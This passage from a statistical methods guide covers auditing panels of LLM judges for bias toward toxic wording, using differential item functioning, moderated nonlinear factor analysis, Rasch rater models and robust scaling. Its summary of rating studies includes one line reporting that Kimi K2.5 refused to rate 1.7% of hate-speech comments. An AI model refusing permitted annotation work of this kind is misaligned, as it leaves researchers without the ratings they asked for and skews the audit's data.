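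The chi-square test, which compares the fit of successive models to check each level of invariance, becomes too strict in large samples. Analysts therefore also use two fit indices, the RMSEA and the CFI, and commonly reject invariance if the RMSEA rises or the CFI falls by more than 0.01. D'Urso and colleagues simulated questionnaires of 5 and 25 items in which invariance held. With 5 items, the RMSEA rule wrongly rejected equal loadings in more than 10% of runs. With 5 items and a small sample, the CFI rule did too. A typical panel has few judges as items and many texts as the sample, so neither the chi-square test nor the RMSEA rule is safe to use alone.

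### Letting the parameters vary with toxicity

All these tests compare two groups, but toxicity is a matter of degree. A cut at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 separates texts that score 0.49 and 0.51, while treating 0.51 and 0.99 as the same. The result also depends on where the cut is made and how toxicity is distributed among the texts. Suppose toxic wording raises the log-odds of a high harm score by 1 between the bottom and the top of the toxicity scale, and texts are spread evenly along it. The two halves have average toxicities of 0.25 and 0.75, so a comparison between them would find a shift of only about 0.5.

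Bauer (2017), in *A more general model for testing measurement invariance and differential item functioning*, argued for moderated nonlinear factor analysis (MNLFA), which lets a model's parameters depend on several variables at once, whether these are categories or continuous measures. Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning*, combine it with the graded response model. In their form of the model, the log-odds of a score of at least k are λθ − τₖ. The loading λ equals α, and the threshold τₖ equals αβₖ. For a text with toxicity t, each parameter then gets its own equation:

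- threshold: τₖ(t) = τₖ₀ + δt
- loading: λ(t) = λ₀ + γt
- average harm: ωt
- variance of harm: exp(κt)

The first two equations describe the judge, which has uniform DIF if δ is not zero and nonuniform DIF if γ is not zero. The last two describe the texts and allow for impact.

For the judge with α = 2, the threshold for a score of 4 is τ₄₀ = 2. With δ = −1 and γ = 0, the threshold falls to 1 for the most toxic texts, which reproduces the uniform DIF in the first table of this section. The model also covers texts of intermediate toxicity. For a text with θ = 0.5, the chance of scoring at least 4 rises from 27% at t = 0 to 33% at t = 0.3, 40% at t = 0.6 and 50% at t = 1.

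*Differential Item Functioning by Multiple Variables using Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (Student and McCormick, 2025) shows how the same variable can produce both impact and DIF. In its school example, pupils with a language score one unit higher have an average ability 0.8 units higher. One item is also easier for them, by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, than for pupils of equal ability with the lower language score. Toxicity could likewise predict harm well and still distort a judge's scores.

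Testing several variables in one model helps when they overlap. An auditor could include profanity, insults, text length and second-person address to find out which of them shifts the thresholds. The model can also include nonlinear effects. *Observing the World Through Your Own Lenses*, a study of beliefs about how scientific knowledge develops, included squared terms and found curved DIF effects in two questionnaire items. Similarly, the first swearword in a text might change a judge's score a lot and the tenth hardly at all.

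This flexibility requires many parameters. For ordered scores, Student and McCormick suggest a single shift per item and variable, as in the equation for τₖ, because a separate shift for every threshold would add too many. That simplification would misrepresent the judge whose only bias is that it never gives a 1 to texts with swearing, since the model would spread the effect over all four thresholds. Another option is the lasso, which shrinks weak effects to zero. It tends to keep one large effect and suppress others, so if swearing and insults usually occur together, it may attribute the effect to swearing alone when both matter.

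The model also assumes that the texts are independent. *Longitudinal change in restricted and repetitive behaviors from 8-36 months* had repeated observations of the same children, so it first fitted the model to a subset of 180 independent observations and then checked the results on a second subset. An auditor with ten paraphrases of each text could similarly fit the model to one paraphrase per text and check the results on another.

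A judge with DIF can stay in the panel. A model that correctly represents the judge's shift can adjust the harm estimates for it, which is useful when removing the judge would leave too few scores.

### Errors in the toxicity score

The toxicity score t usually comes from a classifier, and MNLFA treats it as exact, so random errors in t make a biased judge look fairer than it is. For example, if t has a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 with harm, and the relations are linear, the analysis will recover only (0.8 − 0.6²) / (1 − 0.6²), or 69%, of the true shift.

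Systematic errors are worse because they can change what the result means. The conventional toxicity classifier in the HateCheck experiments flagged about half of the harmless English sentences, some of which only mention an identity group. If a judge overrates the harm of the same sentences, toxic wording will appear to raise the judge's scores, although mentioning a group is not toxic wording. A classifier can also give high toxicity scores to politely expressed hatred, in which case t partly measures harm itself. Repeating the analysis with a different measure, such as a count of swearwords or human ratings of tone alone, would show whether the result depends on the classifier.

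The source of the scores also needs to remain available. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of Google's free toxicity-scoring service and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Repeating a Perspective-based audit after that date will require saved scores. A downloadable classifier avoids this problem and cannot change without the auditor's knowledge.

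### Prompt variants and the reliability of judges

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ratings of summaries, dialogue, chatbot responses and generated images. The items were four versions of each judge's prompt: the original, one with typos in five words, one with up to three extra line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms.

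The first phase uses two measures to check whether the judge is consistent, without using human ratings. For the first, prompt consistency, the researchers calculated how much estimated quality varied among texts that received the same score. They did this for each of the four prompt versions, then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. A figure of 0.10 or less counts as acceptable. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts instead of uncertainty. It should be at least 0.70.

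| Judge and rating task | Prompt consistency (lower is better) | Marginal reliability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance of summaries | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fluency of summaries | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual consistency of summaries | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, match between image and instructions | 1.32 | 0.94 |

Only the first row meets both standards, and no judge met them on every task. Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, for a yes/no rating of whether a dialogue response was understandable. This may be because nearly all the responses were understandable, which leaves little real variation to measure. A harm judge could have low reliability for the same reason on mostly harmless texts.

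Prompt and scale both clearly affected the results. Detailed definitions reduced GPT-4o's prompt-consistency figure for the naturalness of dialogue from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for reasoning reduced it to 0.01. Replacing the three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

The second phase compares the judges with people. The first measure divides a judge's gap in estimated quality between the highest- and lowest-scored texts by the same gap for human raters. This ratio was above 1 in nearly every case and reached 4.4 for images. The second is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, where 0 means the distributions are identical.

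The distance would be a poor test for bias against toxic wording because it does not compare the estimates text by text. Suppose people rate half of the texts in a collection as polite but harmful and the other half as rude but harmless. A judge that swapped the two halves' harm estimates would match the human distribution overall, giving a distance of 0. The study also plots estimated quality against human scores, which would reveal such a complete reversal but would not show whether wording caused it.

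The study contains no harm ratings and does not group texts by wording. It suggests using DIF in future work on other biases, such as a preference for long answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026) observes that psychometric studies of LLM judges have mainly examined reliability and agreement with people. It examines whether the ratings that a psychometric model explains poorly are the same for humans and LLMs.

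A judge can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's invariance to irrelevant changes from its sensitivity to relevant ones and proves that neither determines the other. For example, a judge that gives every text a 3 is perfectly invariant but completely insensitive. Agreement with people was a poor guide to what a judge measures, as in the apology experiments described earlier. In five public collections of labels, predictors that used only the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Random guessing would match about half, so surface form explains only part of the human votes.

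## Rater models and what they found about LLMs

A rater model estimates the effects of the text, the question and the judge separately. It can also test for differential rater functioning (DRF), in which a judge's readiness to flag depends on the kind of text. *Rating the Raters* ran such tests on nine LLMs, but it grouped comments by the people they targeted, not by their wording.

### The many-facet Rasch model

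The usual rater model is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989. For rater j answering question i about text n, it is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

Pₖ is the probability of answer k on an ordered scale, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower answer. The other terms are:

- θₙ, the harm score of the text
- δᵢ, the difficulty of the question, which is high if few texts earn a "yes"
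- αⱼ, the severity of the rater
- τₖ, the threshold for answer k

The word "severity" comes from exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks. A severe rater of harm likewise gives low harm scores, so a judge that flags everything as harmful has very low severity.

Suppose judges answer a yes/no question with δ = 0.5 and τ = 0 about a text with θ = 1. A judge with α = −0.5 has log-odds of 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, or a 73% chance of answering "yes". A judge with α = 0.5 has log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance. Unlike the graded response model, this model compares neighbouring answers and assumes the same discrimination for every judge.

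The basic model also gives each judge one severity for all texts. To test for DRF, an analyst adds a correction for each combination of judge and group of texts. An auditor of toxic wording could fit

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − γᵢtₙ − βⱼtₙ,

where tₙ is 1 for a toxically worded text and 0 for a plain one. The term γᵢ is the change in question i's difficulty when the wording is toxic, which is DIF in the question. The term βⱼ is the change in judge j's severity, which is DRF. If β is −0.7, toxic wording doubles the odds of the higher of two neighbouring answers, because exp(0.7) is about 2. A judge with a 20% chance of saying "yes" to a plain text would then have a 33% chance for an equally harmful rude one.

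These two terms need outside information. Without it, a bias shared by every judge would again look like real harm, and the β values would show only how the judges differ from each other. Fixing θ at values from human ratings avoids both problems, provided those ratings do not depend on wording. The auditor can then constrain the γ values to average zero, so that β captures each judge's overall shift. Because the model has no separate slopes, it tests only for uniform DRF. Estimating β separately for mildly and severely harmful texts would reveal a shift that varies with harm.

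The auditor must also decide how large a shift matters. *Rating the Raters* used the Facets software, and a page of the Facets manual, Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, suggests that the smallest shift that matters might be an average difference of perhaps half a score point between observed and expected ratings.

### Nine LLMs on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* uses comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, introduced in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). The corpus contains 50,070 social media comments and ratings from 11,143 people, who answered ten questions about each comment they read. The milder questions ask about the comment's sentiment and whether it is disrespectful, insulting or humiliating. The more extreme ones ask whether it dehumanises a group, calls for violence against it or calls for mass killing. One question asks whether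 the comment is hate speech.

The researchers first estimated the comments' hate scores and the questions' difficulties from the human ratings alone. They then asked nine LLMs the same questions, held those scores and difficulties fixed, and estimated how severe each LLM was on this human scale. The severities below come from 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. A lower severity means the LLM flags comments more readily.

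| LLM | Severity, all questions in one prompt | Severity, one question per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | −0.40 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | −1.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | −0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | −0.11 |

With all the questions in one prompt, every LLM flagged more readily than the median human. The gap of 1.09 between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 means that Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 LLMs, more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index). LLMs do not always differ from people in severity. In *Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 conference paper on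 scoring student writing, an LLM was about as severe overall as the human expert.

When each question had its own prompt, the severities of six of the eight retested LLMs moved by less than 0.2. The researchers describe the severities as largely consistent, which is fair for these six. But MiniMax flagged much more readily than before, and Llama went from flagging the most readily of the eight to the least.

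Most of the LLMs also flagged less readily when the order of the questions was reversed, so that the prompt began with mass killing and ended with sentiment. The change was significant for Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, which had the four lowest capability scores. The reversal divided the odds of the more hateful answer by 1.31 for MiniMax and by 1.84 for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS change would reduce a 50% chance to 35%.

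Next, the researchers added a term for each pairing of LLM and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. All nine LLMs were more likely to answer "yes" to the hate speech question than their general severity would predict. They were mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people, called for violence or called for mass killing. For example, 65% of people but only two of the nine LLMs said that a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising. The researchers suggest that LLMs take the extreme questions more literally than people do, but call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near a mention of a targeted group. If so, the LLMs are responding to a surface feature, but the study did not test this explanation.

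The paper marks results as significant starting at the 10% level and mentions no correction for multiple tests, so chance could account for up to about nine of the 30 results. A joint test of all 90 terms was still highly significant.

The LLMs also had trouble with the answer scales. When the researchers fitted the model to LLM ratings alone, it ranked the comments almost as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. But the thresholds between answers were out of order for the three most extreme questions. It should take more hatefulness to move from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". When it takes less, "agree" is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness.

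Agreement statistics did not reveal this problem. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 among the LLMs and 0.70 among people. Nine judges would agree perfectly if they used only the two extreme answers and all chose the same one for each text, but their five-point scale would then work as a yes/no question. When the corpus was built, a similar fault was found in human answers about mass killing, and the five options were merged into two. An auditor could do the same before estimating DRF. The graded response model would not show the fault because its thresholds are always in order.

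The analysis closest to an audit of toxic wording used 5,990 comments, each aimed at one of 14 groups defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion or sexuality. Of the 126 combinations of LLM and target group, 82 showed significant differential rater functioning (DRF). All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. For comments about black people, the more capable LLMs generally flagged less readily than expected and the less capable ones more readily.

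This analysis groups comments by target identity rather than surface toxicity, so it puts a civil argument for deporting Muslims in the same group as an obscene joke about them. Identity and toxicity may also be correlated, since comments about some groups may contain more slurs than comments about others. Part of an apparent identity effect could then come from wording, or the reverse, so an auditor should include both in the model.

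The researchers limit their findings to a mostly English corpus of hate speech. They collected one set of answers per comment from each LLM and acknowledge that other prompts could change the estimates. Studying fraud or dangerous instructions would require separate questions and a new check that those questions measure harm.

### The people who set the scale

The LLM results depend on whose ratings define the scale. *Rating the Raters* builds on a 2022 study by Sachdeva and colleagues, which found that annotators label comments differently when a group they identify with is the target. Annotators could also underrate hatred of a group that few of them belong to. An LLM that rated such hatred correctly would then appear to flag it too readily.

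People who rate the safety of chatbots differ as well. In the DICES-350 dataset, 104 people each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke unsafe responses from Google's LaMDA chatbot. Asian raters called 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, white raters 28.7% and all others 33.9%. In a rater model that allows for each person's severity, the log-odds of an unsafe rating are 1.05 lower for white raters than for Asian raters (standard error 0.47). The standard error is large despite the 36,400 ratings because the comparison depends on only 25 white and 21 Asian raters. There is weak evidence that the differences also vary with the topic of the conversation, which would be differential rater functioning (DRF).

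*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of an AI system's output from its human raters' severity (a tendency to give low scores) and centrality (a preference for the middle of the scale). The correction is most useful when different people rate different texts, because a text that happened to get four severe raters would otherwise look less harmful than it is.

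Random error in the human ratings can also make a fair LLM look biased if comments about one group are more hateful on average, as in the Mantel-Haenszel example. The model treats hate scores as exact, but some of the 5,990 comments had only four human raters, so their scores are imprecise.

*LLM Judges as Raters* used a second human rating to address a similar problem. On Portuguese essays, LLMs appeared to overrate weak work and underrate strong work, but random error in the human marks would produce the same pattern. The study therefore took four sets of English essays with two human marks per essay, sorted the essays by the first mark and compared the LLMs' marks with the second, whose errors had not affected the sorting. The pattern remained in two sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the other. An auditor with two human ratings per text could do the same, although this would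 not help if both raters reacted to the wording.

### Dependent ratings

A rater model treats any variation in ratings that the text, question and rater do not explain as independent noise. The Winsteps manual recommends fit statistics for checking whether raters "behave like independent experts". LLM judges often do not, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine LLMs from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the design effect converts this into a loss of information:

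design effect = 1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation = 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13.

With a design effect of 4.13, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Standard errors grow by the square root of the design effect, so they should be about twice as large as those calculated by assuming independence.

This can change the result of an audit. Suppose nine judges rate 1,000 harmless texts, 500 plainly worded and 500 toxically worded, so every flag is an error. They flag 10% of the plainly worded texts and 12% of the toxically worded ones.

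| | Assuming independence | With a design effect of 4.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of verdicts per group | 4,500 | 1,090 |
| Standard error of the 2-point gap | 0.66 points | 1.34 points |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The gap looks highly significant in the first column, but in the second it could easily be due to chance.

Kohli did not study verdicts on harm, for which the correlation may be different, but it was similar (0.44) when the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference, since their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of judges from the same developer. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46. People were more independent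 than the LLMs. On the three sentence and story tasks, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

One judge's answers to different questions about the same text can also be dependent. In *Rating the Raters*, the tests for target identity have up to 7,959 degrees of freedom, although each LLM rated only 5,990 comments, so the tests must treat an LLM's ten answers about one comment as independent. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the leftover errors in the five marks that a judge gave an essay had an average correlation of 0.26. If the errors in the ten answers were equally correlated, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.26 = 3.3, and the standard errors should be 1.8 times as large. Some of the 82 significant results would probably disappear. The joint test would still be significant, because dividing its chi-square of 2,723 by 3.3 leaves more than 800, and the threshold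 is about 163. The tests for individual questions do not have this problem because they use one answer per comment.

Repeated runs of the same LLM judge are not independent ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 LLMs mark 977 Portuguese essays three times each. Apart from general severity, a judge's disagreement with the other judges about an essay had a variance of 3,471 for the part that recurred in every run and 1,877 for the part that changed between runs. The recurring part is 65% of the total, so three runs are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.65), or 1.3, independent ratings, and unlimited runs would be equivalent to only 1.5. The study found that averaging several runs made scores more stable but did not bring them up to human accuracy. Its check of how well the Rasch model fitted used only each judge's first run. Even then, the fit statistics were between 0.11 and 0.78, where 1 is the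 expected value, so the marks were much more predictable than independent marks would be.

Shared errors can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to 17 LLMs' and eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Estimated reliability was 0.95 for the LLMs and 0.86 for the people. The LLM panel was more than twice as large, which by itself raises reliability, and the model can't separate an error that all the judges make from a real property of the summary. The two panels' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37, rising to 0.69 when the comparison included only expert raters and the larger LLMs.

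The same study calculated the average leftover error for each summary on each of four criteria, such as coherence. The LLMs' errors barely correlated with people's (0.09), even though the two panels partly agreed about quality. An auditor could compare leftover errors for toxic and plain texts to see whether a judge measures harm less accurately in one group of texts.

A bootstrap that resamples texts gives more realistic standard errors. The auditor draws texts with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each text together, refits the model, and repeats this, typically about 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates then reflects the dependence between verdicts on the same text. This method is enough for conclusions about the judges in the audit. A claim about LLM judges in general would also need enough independent judges, and nine may be too few.

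### Changes in prompt and version

The model gives each judge a fixed severity, but a judge's severity can change with the wording of its prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts for judging whether responses to HarmBench requests were harmful. All twelve used the same definition of harm. They differed in whether they asked for a verdict on each claim in the response or one overall verdict, and in whether they told the judge that it was a safety expert. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

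The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Two prompts that differed only in wording gave 13.3% and 33.3%, a difference of about 1.2 in log-odds. This difference is slightly larger than the gap between the most and least severe LLMs in *Rating the Raters*, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

Most of this instability came from copyright, where the harmful rate varied by up to 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. The judge never flagged a harassment response under any prompt, so the lack of variation in that category is not evidence of stability. Zhang had no human labels and so could not say which prompt was most accurate.

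A prompt that raises a judge's readiness to flag texts by the same amount for rude and polite ones changes α but not β. But a prompt could also change how the judge reacts to rudeness, so an auditor should estimate β with several wordings of the prompt. The effect of rewording may also depend on the language. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that paraphrasing the marking instructions preserved the order of the judges' severities much better in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) than in English (0.56).

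Severity can change just as much between versions of a model. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite averaged 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five pairs of versions in the study differed by more than chance could explain. The provider withdrew one of the models from the researcher's account partway through the study.

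*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a combination of model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, output parser and serving software, so changing any of these creates a new judge. "Dark current" is a judge's tendency to prefer one of two identical answers. It was rare on the main benchmark, but other results depended strongly on the configuration. With a stricter criterion, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better of two answers 59% of the time instead of 82%, mainly because the model declared many more ties. On the same 102 pairs, Qwen3.8's rate fell only from 91% to 90%. An adjustment for one judge's reaction to a prompt may therefore be wrong for another judge.

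The parser determines which verdicts are missing. In one configuration that Usami and colleagues tested, 211 of 612 responses were invalid because they were inside code formatting. In *Rating the Raters*, Kimi K2.5 refused to rate 1.7% of the 5,990 comments. If judges refuse mostly when a text contains slurs, excluding missing verdicts removes some of the texts that matter most to the audit. An auditor should report the share of missing verdicts separately for toxic and plain wording.

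*LLM Judges as Raters* recommends regularly giving a judge the same set of texts to detect changes between versions. In its simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100. For an audit of toxic wording, half of the set should be toxically worded texts and half equally harmful texts in plain wording, because an update could change β without changing the judge's average score. Detecting a change in the gap between the two halves' average scores takes about four times as many texts as detecting an equally large change in the overall average.

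## When every judge shares the same bias

If every judge on a panel overreacts to toxic wording by the same amount, their verdicts look exactly like those of fair judges rating texts that are more harmful. No analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases, however many texts or judges it includes. An auditor has to add an assumption or outside information, and each can fail in a different way.

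### Why the verdicts cannot reveal it

Suppose the log-odds that judge j flags text i are

θᵢ − bⱼ + γⱼzᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the text's underlying harm, bⱼ is the judge's severity, and zᵢ is 1 for toxic wording and 0 for plain wording. The judge's bias is γⱼ, the amount that toxic wording adds to the log-odds of a flag when harm is equal.

Now choose any number c, add czᵢ to the harm of every text and subtract c from the bias of every judge:

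(θᵢ + czᵢ) − bⱼ + (γⱼ − c)zᵢ = θᵢ − bⱼ + γⱼzᵢ.

The new terms cancel, so every predicted flag rate stays the same and we can't tell from the data which value of c is correct. We can still determine the difference between two judges' biases, because subtracting one bias from the other removes c.

For example, judges A, B and C might have biases of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, so toxic wording multiplies their odds of flagging a text by 2.2, 2.7 and 3.3. To estimate these biases, an analyst must add a restriction, such as setting the average bias to zero. This means choosing c = 1.0, so the biases appear as −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Judge B then looks unbiased, and judge A looks slightly lenient towards rude texts.

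The analysis attributes the shared bias to the texts, so it overestimates the harm of those with toxic wording. The table shows this for a toxically worded text with a true harm of −1, when all three judges have a severity of 0.

| Judge | True account: harm −1, biased judges | Alternative account: harm 0, nearly fair judges | Flag rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 45% |
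| B | −1 + 1.0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 50% |
| C | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 55% |

All three judges would flag an equally harmful text in plain wording only 27% of the time. Under the alternative account, that gap is mostly impact, meaning a real difference in harm between the groups of texts.

The problem also affects models in which judges differ in discrimination. Wallin and Huang (2026), in their review *Differential Item Functioning*, show that a shift of c in the latent variable changes each item's DIF by c times its discrimination. Suppose two judges both have a bias of 1, but their discriminations are 1 and 2. Raising the harm of toxic texts by 1 makes the biases appear as 0 and −1, so the first judge looks fair and the second lenient. Raising it by 0.5 makes them appear as 0.5 and 0, so the first judge looks harsh and the second fair. An analyst can tell that the judges differ,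 but not which of them is biased.

Nonuniform DIF can go undetected in the same way. If toxic wording halves every judge's discrimination, the same verdicts could equally come from unaffected judges rating toxic texts whose harm varies half as much.

### Differences between judges

Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude from this ambiguity that DIF is not a property of a single item. In the Rasch model, the responses determine only the relative difficulty of items, so Bechger and Maris test whether the relative difficulty of two items differs between groups. For the three judges above, the differences are 0.2 between A and B, 0.2 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C, whatever the value of c.

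Bechger and Maris's reanalysis of a test for trainee teachers shows how the usual approach can go wrong. The 2,768 students came either from vocational education or directly from secondary school. Three standard methods all flagged the same four of six questions. After they removed two of the four, the methods cleared the other two and flagged a question that had previously passed. Comparing the questions in pairs explained the reversal by revealing three clusters, with one, two and three members. The relative difficulty of two questions differed between the student groups only if the questions came from different clusters, and which cluster was fair could not be determined from the data.

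Wallin and Huang add that a difference within a pair doesn't show which item is responsible, and that two items can both be unfair without differing. For example, two judges with the same bias against swearing would pass the pair test.

The differences between judges are still enough for some decisions. An auditor who knows that all the judges are too harsh on rude texts can choose the one with the lowest γ, or check whether an update has made a judge harsher than the rest of the panel. But if the judges were all too lenient, with true biases of −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8, the differences would be the same and the judge with the lowest γ would be the most biased.

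### What different restrictions assume

Suppose toxic texts really are 0.7 more harmful than plain ones on average. The three judges' verdicts then give very different results under different restrictions.

| Restriction | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Extra harm of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| The average bias is zero | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Judge A is fair | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
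| Toxic and plain texts are equally harmful on average | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Human raters are fair, although their true bias is 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Every row fits the judges' verdicts equally well, because each judge's bias and the extra harm of toxic texts add up to the same total in every row. For judge B, that total is 1.7.

Assuming that toxic texts and other texts are equally harmful on average rules out impact, so any real difference in harm counts as bias. Even a fair judge would appear to have a bias of 0.7. This assumption is hard to defend for texts collected from the internet, but a weaker one may be useful. If an auditor has good reason to believe that toxic texts are at most 1.0 more harmful on average, judge B's bias must be at least 0.7, which still doubles the odds of a flag.

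### Assuming that most judges are fair

Another approach assumes that most of the panel is fair and treats the biased judges as exceptions. The purification procedure described earlier depends on this assumption, as do several newer methods that choose c automatically.

Wallin and Huang give an example with five test questions whose true DIF effects are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who wrongly uses the last question as the anchor gets −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so the three fair questions look biased and the most biased one looks fair. The analyst can instead choose the c that minimizes the total size of the DIF effects. In the Rasch model, this c is the median of the effects. Here the median is 0, so the method recovers the true values.

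The true biases of judges A, B and C have a median of 1.0 and a total size of 3.0. Subtracting 1.0 from each bias reduces the total to 0.4, so the method selects these shifted biases instead of the true ones. Bayesian methods with priors centered near zero for each bias similarly favor the shifted biases.

Robust scaling treats DIF as a problem of finding outliers. Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, fits the model separately to each group, so each item gives its own estimate of the difference between the groups. Without DIF, these estimates would differ only by sampling error. The method gives full weight to an item whose estimate is at the centre, about 56% to one halfway to a cut-off, and none to one beyond it. The cut-off depends on the item's standard error, and with the usual setting an item without DIF loses all its weight about 5% of the time.

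Suppose five judges have the same biases as Wallin and Huang's questions (0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8) and equal discriminations of 1, and the toxic half of the texts is 0.7 more harmful than the rest. The judges' estimates of the extra harm are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 1.3 and 1.5. Their average is 0.98, but with enough texts robust scaling ignores the last two judges and gives the correct 0.7. If every judge's bias rises by 1.0, the estimates become 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 2.3 and 2.5. Robust scaling then gives 1.7 and the same bias estimates as before, so the three judges whose bias is now 1.0 still appear unbiased.

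Halpin explains why no such method can be expected to tolerate DIF in half of the items. If half are biased by the same amount, a shift in the latent variable makes that half look fair and the other half look biased in the opposite direction. Counting the items in each half cannot show which half is biased, so the analyst needs an external criterion.

*Differential Test Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2024) proves that, with enough respondents, the robust estimate settles on the most common value among the items, here the judges. If all the biased judges had different biases, two fair judges would in principle be enough, because only they would agree. But the theorem requires standard errors much smaller than the differences between judges, and biases of 0.8 and 1.0 are hard to tell apart. If most judges have nearly the same bias, the estimate will settle near that bias.

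In Halpin's simulations, up to 10 of 20 items had a bias of half a standard deviation in the same direction. With at least 350 people in each group, the robust estimate stayed fairly accurate when fewer than half of the items were biased. When exactly half were biased and each group had 500 people, the estimates split into two clusters, one around the true value and one half a standard deviation away from it.

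Halpin also uses the gap between a plain average and the robust estimate to measure how much DIF distorts a comparison of groups. On a physics test taken by 731 students, men led by 1.00 standard deviation in the plain average and by 0.88 in the robust estimate. An auditor could use the same comparison to measure how much a few outlying judges inflate the apparent harm of toxic texts. A bias common to all the judges would be in both figures, so the gap between them would not reveal it.

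The majority assumption is doubtful for LLM judges. In the experiments on surface features described earlier, all seven LLMs flagged news comments containing "you" too often, and nine of eleven judges strongly favoured a response that began with an apology. Neither feature is toxic wording, but these results show that most of a panel can err in the same direction, which is consistent with the correlated errors of LLM judges. Bechger and Maris say that the belief that items with DIF must be a minority is an opinion, which data cannot confirm or refute. They also report the psychometrician Norman Verhelst's objection that items with DIF might be a minority in one test and a majority in another. Likewise, a judge that gives the same verdicts could look biased on one panel and fair on another.

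### Comparing a judge with human scoring

*Differential Item Functioning for AI-Scored Assessments* (Hait, 2026) documents aiDIF, a software package that applies robust scaling to tests marked by both people and an AI system. The package looks for DIF under each kind of marking, then calculates the differential AI scoring bias (DASB), which is how much more the switch from human to AI marking changes an item's intercept in one group than in the other.

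The package's tutorial, *Introduction to aiDIF*, includes an artificial example with six questions. Two of them show why the comparison with people needs care.

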